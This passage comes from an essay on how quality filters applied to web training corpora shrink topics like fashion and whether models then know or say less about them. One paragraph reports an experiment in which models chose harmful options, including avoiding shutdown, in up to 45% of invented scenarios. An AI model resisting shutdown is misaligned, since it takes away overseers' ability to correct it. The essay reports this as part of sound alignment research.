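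Even with perfect figures on use, a developer would not know how much text to include on each subject. A million people may ask how long to boil an egg, and a few good pages are enough to cover the question, while a rare question about a drug interaction may need a large medical literature. Use also depends on what models already do well. If a chatbot gives poor advice about clothes, people will stop asking, and the subject will look unimportant in the records.

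### The tasks models are meant to do

A developer can instead treat the corpus as a tool for producing certain abilities in a model. If some text develops those abilities better than other text, the best mix of topics is the one that develops them best. Developers apply this standard, which is less about representation than usefulness, when they adjust a corpus to improve test scores.

Filtering out fashion pages is then a problem for a model used as a shop's assistant, but probably not for one used as a physics tutor. Lucy and colleagues advise caution before using a general model for work that involves a particular field's language, since filters may have removed much of that field's writing.

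This standard depends on which tasks someone chooses. In the experiments with tuned mixtures, the best share for fashion can be zero or double its original share, depending on the test. A developer who uses only tests of school subjects gives little weight to knowledge of food and clothes, perhaps without meaning to. Tests drawn from records of real use would bring this standard closer to the standard of users, though developers would still have to decide which users and requests to include.

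### A million shoe listings

Suppose a crawl of 100 million pages contains a million near-identical shoe listings from ten retailers and a thousand essays about shoes, each by a different shoemaker. Two filters each keep 2,000 of these shoe pages and every other page in the crawl. Filter A keeps all the essays and a thousand varied listings, while Filter B keeps 2,000 listings and no essays.

Both filters cut the share of pages about shoes from 1% to 0.002%, an amplification factor of 0.002. A study that measured only topics would report the same loss for both, but the filters differ by the other standards.

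| Standard | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| The crawl | Essays rise from 0.1% to 50% of shoe pages | Listings stay at nearly 100% of shoe pages |
| The whole web | Unknown | Unknown |
| The people who write | All the shoemakers remain | All the shoemakers are gone |
| The people who use models | Text on buying, making and repairing shoes | Text on buying shoes only |
| The tasks | Better for advice on repairs | Perhaps better for reading product data |

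If we compare formats as well as topics, Filter B matches the crawl more closely, even though it deletes every essay, because nearly all the shoe pages were listings to begin with. This is a strong reason not to use the crawl as the goal. The crawl is still useful as a baseline. Researchers can use large changes in a topic's share to decide where to look, but they then have to read the removed pages or sort them by format and owner.

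Filter A is not ideal either, because two thousand pages may be too few for a subject that many people ask about. A developer could repeat the surviving pages or collect more essays without putting the million listings back.

### Why no corpus is general-purpose

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that "there is no truly general-purpose corpus". They argue that nobody can collect a random sample of everything people have written, so anyone building a corpus has to judge which text is worth including. Such judgments conflict. Prize juries, fact-checkers and exam markers reward different writing and have different assumptions about what good language is. Gururangan and colleagues call these assumptions language ideologies, a term from linguistics. They also say that the best text for training a model may depend on what the model is for.

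No corpus can be neutral, but some are narrower than others. A corpus with plenty of text on science, law, cooking and clothes suits more purposes than one that has lost most of its text on cooking and clothes, even if neither suits every purpose. "General-purpose" can still be a useful description if the developer says which purposes it covers.

Common Crawl's director told Baack that the archive should keep even offensive pages, because hate speech researchers need them, and that users should do their own filtering. This gives developers more choice than a single filtered corpus would, but they often reuse a few filtered versions, so one team's filtering decisions can affect many models. Baack recommends that independent organisations maintain a wider range of filtered versions and update them in response to criticism, and that Common Crawl consider requiring developers to disclose their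 filters.

Gururangan and colleagues recommend that individual developers document why they included each source, even if the reason is only that it was available or improved performance. BigScience, a research project that built an open multilingual model in 2021 and 2022, gave a similarly practical reason. According to Baack, it included filtered Common Crawl text partly because leaving it out could have made comparisons with earlier models invalid. Readers can judge the choice on that reason, which doesn't involve a claim that the text represents anyone.

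A developer who wants to claim more should say what the corpus is meant to represent and publish figures that fit that standard. Topic shares before and after each filter are enough to compare the corpus with the crawl. A claim about writers also needs counts of sites and their owners, and a claim about users needs a breakdown of their requests in the same categories as the text. A random sample of the removed pages would let readers who prefer a different standard check whether a filter had removed shoe listings or pages written by shoemakers.

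## Whether removed topics change what models know and say

When a filter reduces a topic's share of the training data, users notice only if models trained on that data know less about the topic or describe it differently. Experiments show that models fail to learn facts when researchers delete the text that states them, and that changing the text on one subject can change the views a model expresses. But nobody seems to have published an experiment that reduces the share of text on a topic such as fashion or food, as a quality filter does, and then tests a model on that topic. The claim that quality filters narrow what models know and say therefore depends on an argument with four premises.

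| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Filters shrink the topic | Direct measurement, for many filters but not all |
| Models do worse on what they saw less | Experiments on single facts and on one area of biology; correlation across topics |
| Perspectives tied to the topic fade too | Experiments on a few other subjects; inference for topics such as fashion |
| Later training and web search do not restore what was lost | Some experimental support for later training; for facts, experiments show that search often helps |

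The first premise holds for some filters. FineWeb-Edu's filter cut the share of fashion and beauty in one corpus from 2.4% to 0.3%, while CuraWeb's loosened rules left the mix of topics almost unchanged. The other three premises are about the models.

### How often a model needs to see a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took two collections of factual questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data had around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the questions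 about rare facts, which suggests that those questions were not harder in themselves.

To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues grouped questions by their number of relevant documents, sampled 100 from each group, and deleted all the relevant documents for those questions from C4. This removed about 30% of the corpus. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. It did much worse than a model trained on all of C4 on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, and the deletion made little difference. Filtering may therefore do the most damage to facts that were common enough to learn before filtering but are too rare afterwards, since models would probably have missed the most obscure facts, including those about clothes, even without it.

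More recent work extends the correlation from facts to whole topics. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and correct. The topics ranged from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. For 16 models of known size, this formula explained 60% of the variation in accuracy:

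quality = σ(α · log₁₀P + β · log₁₀S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The other three values are fitted to the data. Smith and colleagues used S as a stand-in for how much training text covers the topic, which they did not measure.

BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points, on average, for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. In a straight-line version of Smith and colleagues' formula, a tenfold increase in S raised the quality score by 0.08. If knowledge of fashion follows the same pattern, the roughly tenfold cut by FineWeb-Edu's filter might lower accuracy by 8 to 10 points. This is a rough guess, because both figures come from comparing different facts or topics, which can differ in more than frequency. Within the Llama family, models ten times as large scored about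 0.22 higher, so a model a little over twice as large might make up for the cut.

In the largest models, rarity seems to affect recall more than storage. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly.

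A shortage of fashion text might therefore make a large model less reliable on the subject, though it could still answer some questions correctly. However, developers usually include Wikipedia in training data, so this test provides little evidence about how well models learn facts that appear only on pages a filter removes.

### Models trained with and without filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison by subject in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4, filtered at several cutoffs with the quality classifier from Google's GLaM and PaLM. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on examples of a task) and tested them on question sets from different fields. The table shows the percentage change from a model trained on the unfiltered text. In the last column, the filter removed the highest-scoring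 text instead of the lowest.

| Source or type of question | 91% of text kept | 73% kept | 46% kept | 73% kept, best text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +1.2 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −5.0 |
| Web pages | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −4.5 |
| Books | −2.2 | −3.5 | −6.7 | +2.1 |
| Biomedicine | +6.1 | +1.8 | +1.7 | −2.2 |
| Academic subjects | +6.4 | +1.0 | +0.8 | −2.7 |
| Common sense | +4.7 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
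| *Average of all question sets* | *+2.5* | *+1.2* | *+0.7* | *−3.1* |

Filtering helped with most subjects, even though the models had less text to learn from. The exception was books, where the loss grew as the filter became stricter. This is odd because the classifier's reference text included books, and the classifier gave books high scores. Biomedical and academic writing got low scores, yet the mildest filter improved answers to questions in those fields the most. So a subject's average quality score is a poor guide to whether filtering will hurt a model's knowledge of it.

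Longpre and colleagues also removed one source at a time from the Pile. Without PubMed, an archive of medical research, scores on biomedical questions fell by 5.8%. But removing the academic sources raised scores on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9%. The researchers suggest that general web pages and books cover so many subjects that they can replace a specialised source. Models might similarly still learn about clothes from news, novels and history pages after filtering, but none of the question sets was about fashion, shopping or food.

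*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to removing a single topic. It tested safety filtering meant to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The experiment compared matching models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on a multiple-choice test of this kind of biology, where guessing would give 25%. The filtered models did much worse on that test and no worse on unrelated ones.

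This is strong evidence that removing a topic can leave a gap in a model's knowledge that ordinary benchmarks don't detect. But O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the relevant text, whereas a quality filter usually leaves some.

The timing of the removal matters too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes small models trained without medical text. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective, which suggests the models had already learned much of the subject. Models whose developers tighten the quality cutoff late in training, as Solar Open's did, may therefore lose less knowledge than the final cutoff suggests.

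### Whether 3 billion tokens are enough

A defender of filtering could reply that a small share of a huge corpus is still a lot of text. At 0.3%, fashion would make up 3 billion tokens of a trillion-token corpus, which is more text than 20,000 long novels contain. That should be plenty for a model to learn what linen is or how to wash wool.

The rest of the corpus partly determines whether the text left on a topic after filtering is enough to teach a model less common facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into FineWeb-Edu and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. A model with 70 million parameters remembered almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. Longer training hardly helped. With a 20%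 share, the model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. Training reduces a model's total prediction error, and storing a fact that is rare in the training text reduces that error less than storing a more common pattern. A small model's capacity is therefore used for the common patterns. The threshold falls as models grow, so the 25% figure does not apply to a large commercial model. Rewriting the biographies more compactly also helped, because each fact then appeared more often in the same amount of text.

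The number of tokens about fashion therefore isn't enough to tell how much a model will learn about it. Three billion tokens might repeat a few thousand facts about sizes and fabrics many times, or mention millions of designers and techniques once or twice each.

This work also casts some doubt on using small models to choose topic shares. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's results on a minor subject may be a poor guide to how a larger model would do. The 30-million-parameter models behind Olmo 3's topic shares might have gained nothing from extra fashion text that a larger model could have learned from.

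### Tracing views back to training text

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) traced what OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, wrote about the food and clothing of 110 cultures to its training documents. For cultures that were common in the training data, the model more often named items it had memorised from documents about that culture. For some rare cultures, it named no such items. It also tended to name very common items whatever the culture. A filter that removed food blogs from an already rare culture could make this worse, but the study did not compare filtered and unfiltered data.

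The evidence on political views is also mostly correlational. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly training documents and models supported eight policies, such as stricter limits on migration. The average correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data was 0.88. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for US Supreme Court cases.

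Ceron and colleagues say that their result does not show cause and effect. One reason for caution is that the four pretraining corpora had almost the same pattern of positions, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, so a model's answers would probably match another model's training data nearly as well as its own. This agreement is also mildly reassuring about filters, because developers filtered the corpora quite differently, yet all four leaned the same way on every policy and differed only in how strongly.

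Losing a topic could change the balance of political opinion in the training data. In the same study, left-leaning documents were more often about minority rights and affordable housing, for example, and right-leaning ones about Christianity, taxation and gun laws. A filter that removed most pages about Christianity could make conservative views rarer even if it treated conservative and liberal pages on that subject alike.

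Experiments show that training text can change the views a model expresses. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that open training data contained articles coordinated by the Chinese state. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media, further training on such articles made models' output more favourable towards the Chinese government. This training added strongly slanted text, which may have a larger effect than removing ordinary pages.

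In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one of them without most text about AI, and asked each what an AI assistant would do in thousands of invented situations. The model trained on unfiltered text chose a harmful option, such as avoiding being shut down, 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the filtered model. On a second set of questions, the figures were 40% and 22%. Removing text about AI therefore changed what the model said about AI. But unlike a quality filter that removes dress listings, this filter specifically targeted negative portrayals, such as stories about evil computers, so it selected partly by viewpoint.

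Some views also seem to come from post-training, the later tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave seven base models and their post-trained versions invented disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the base models were close to neutral, although one of those six hardly ever gave a usable answer. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from near neutral to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1 after post-training. Base models may still have leanings that this test does not detect, but the result makes it risky to attribute a chatbot's views to its web data alone.

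The third premise is therefore still an inference for fashion and food. It holds only if a filter removes some perspectives more than others and the remaining text is too scarce or too one-sided for the model to learn those perspectives.

### How an image filter changed DALL·E 2

OpenAI traced a filter's effect from the training data to a model's output and then corrected it. The company's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes the filters for DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It set the classifiers to catch nearly everything harmful, so they removed about 5% of the data, most of which did not violate its content rules.

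To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested two possible causes. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased.

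The filters made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent, which confirmed that they had affected women more. These changes are small compared with what text filters do to fashion, yet the change in pictures of chief executives was obvious. The filters may have removed a larger share of women from images of executives than from the whole collection, or the model may have amplified a small difference.

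OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its example starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting every dog twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and used its estimates to set each image's weight:

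weight = probability of unfiltered ÷ probability of filtered

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would respond to broad kinds of image instead of learning the filter's exact decisions. After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI had found. With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original levels. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company made its filters less selective for the next version, which also reduced the bias against generating women.

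Language model developers could use the same method and weight each surviving page by 1 divided by its topic's amplification factor. But text quality filters often remove most of a corpus, so the weights would be much larger. Fashion pages that survived FineWeb-Edu's filter would need a weight of about 10, and repeating them would not bring back the kinds of fashion writing the filter removed.

The effect on output would also differ between image and text models. A picture of a chief executive has to show a particular person, so a skew in the training images appears directly in the results. A question about washing linen already sets the topic, so a lack of fashion text would lead to a wrong or vague answer. The closest parallel in text is an open-ended request, such as one for a story about a successful person, which leaves the occupation and clothes up to the model.

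### What later training and web search can restore

Ordinary post-training seems unlikely to restore a missing subject by accident. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without dangerous biology stayed well behind even when the researchers tried to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Longpre and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when a model's pretraining text and the test came from different years. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year of difference, even when the fine-tuning examples came from the same year as the test.

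The evidence is mixed on whether removing topics changes the views a model expresses. When Tice and colleagues gave their models the same post-training, the differences between the models shrank but did not disappear. Surprisingly, a model given extra text about badly behaved AI was worse than the unfiltered model before post-training but better afterwards. The effects of a skew in pretraining data can therefore shrink, persist or even reverse by the time people use the model.

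Developers can also add text on purpose. Tice and colleagues added AI-written documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the training text, and harmful choices fell from 45% to 9%. Removing most text about AI had a much smaller effect. A company could likewise license a fashion magazine's archive or generate explanations of how clothes are made, though AI-written text might restore facts about sewing without restoring the views of people who sew. Closed developers use licensed and synthetic data, but they publish too little to show whether it replaces what their filters remove.

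The strongest objection to the fourth premise is that models can search the web for what their training data lacked. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three paragraphs from a search of Wikipedia with each question, accuracy improved at every level of rarity, especially for the rarest facts. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found that their models could use the biology filtered from their training data when it was supplied with the question. An assistant trained on little fashion text could therefore still answer a question about a particular fabric by looking it up.

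Search is also selective, though. Klonick and DiResta (2026) point out in *Invisible Source Skew* that training and search are separate routes by which information reaches an answer. Paywalls and restrictions on crawlers affect which pages a search can use, and some data is increasingly available only to particular companies. A shoemaker's essay that a quality filter removed might turn up in a search, or it might rank below ten retailers. Search also helps only when the assistant uses it, and an assistant asked for a short story will probably write it from what the model learned in training.

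### An experiment that would settle more of the question

To isolate the effect of a topic, researchers would need to train models that differ only in their training text on that topic. Four models would be enough for a first test on fashion.

| Model | Fashion's share of the text | Choice of fashion pages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4% | Random |
| B | 0.3% | Random |
| C | 0.3% | Highest scores from an educational filter |
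| D | 0% | None |

All four models would train on the same number of tokens, with the other topics in the same proportions to one another. Comparing A with B would show the effect of a smaller share, and comparing B with C would show the effect of the filter's choice of pages, which matters most for perspectives. D would show how much the model learns about clothes from pages on other topics.

The tests of knowledge could follow *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which removed biology from a model's training text, then tested the model separately on biology, on related subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and on general subjects such as history. For fashion, the related subjects might be crafts and shopping. The questions should come from a random sample of fashion pages set aside before filtering, because questions based on Wikipedia would favour the kind of knowledge that filters tend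 to keep.

To test whether filtering changes the views models express, researchers could ask models about disputes that fashion writers discuss, such as whether cheap, short-lived clothes do more harm than good, and check whether their answers shift towards the positions taken on the pages the filter kept. They should test each model before post-training, after identical post-training, and with web search switched on.

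Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, so four similar models would take about 80,000, which is a lot but within reach of a well-funded laboratory. Smaller models would need less computing, but researchers should test at least two sizes because of the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found. They should also repeat some of the runs with the text in a different random order, to check whether a small change in the views the models express is due to chance.
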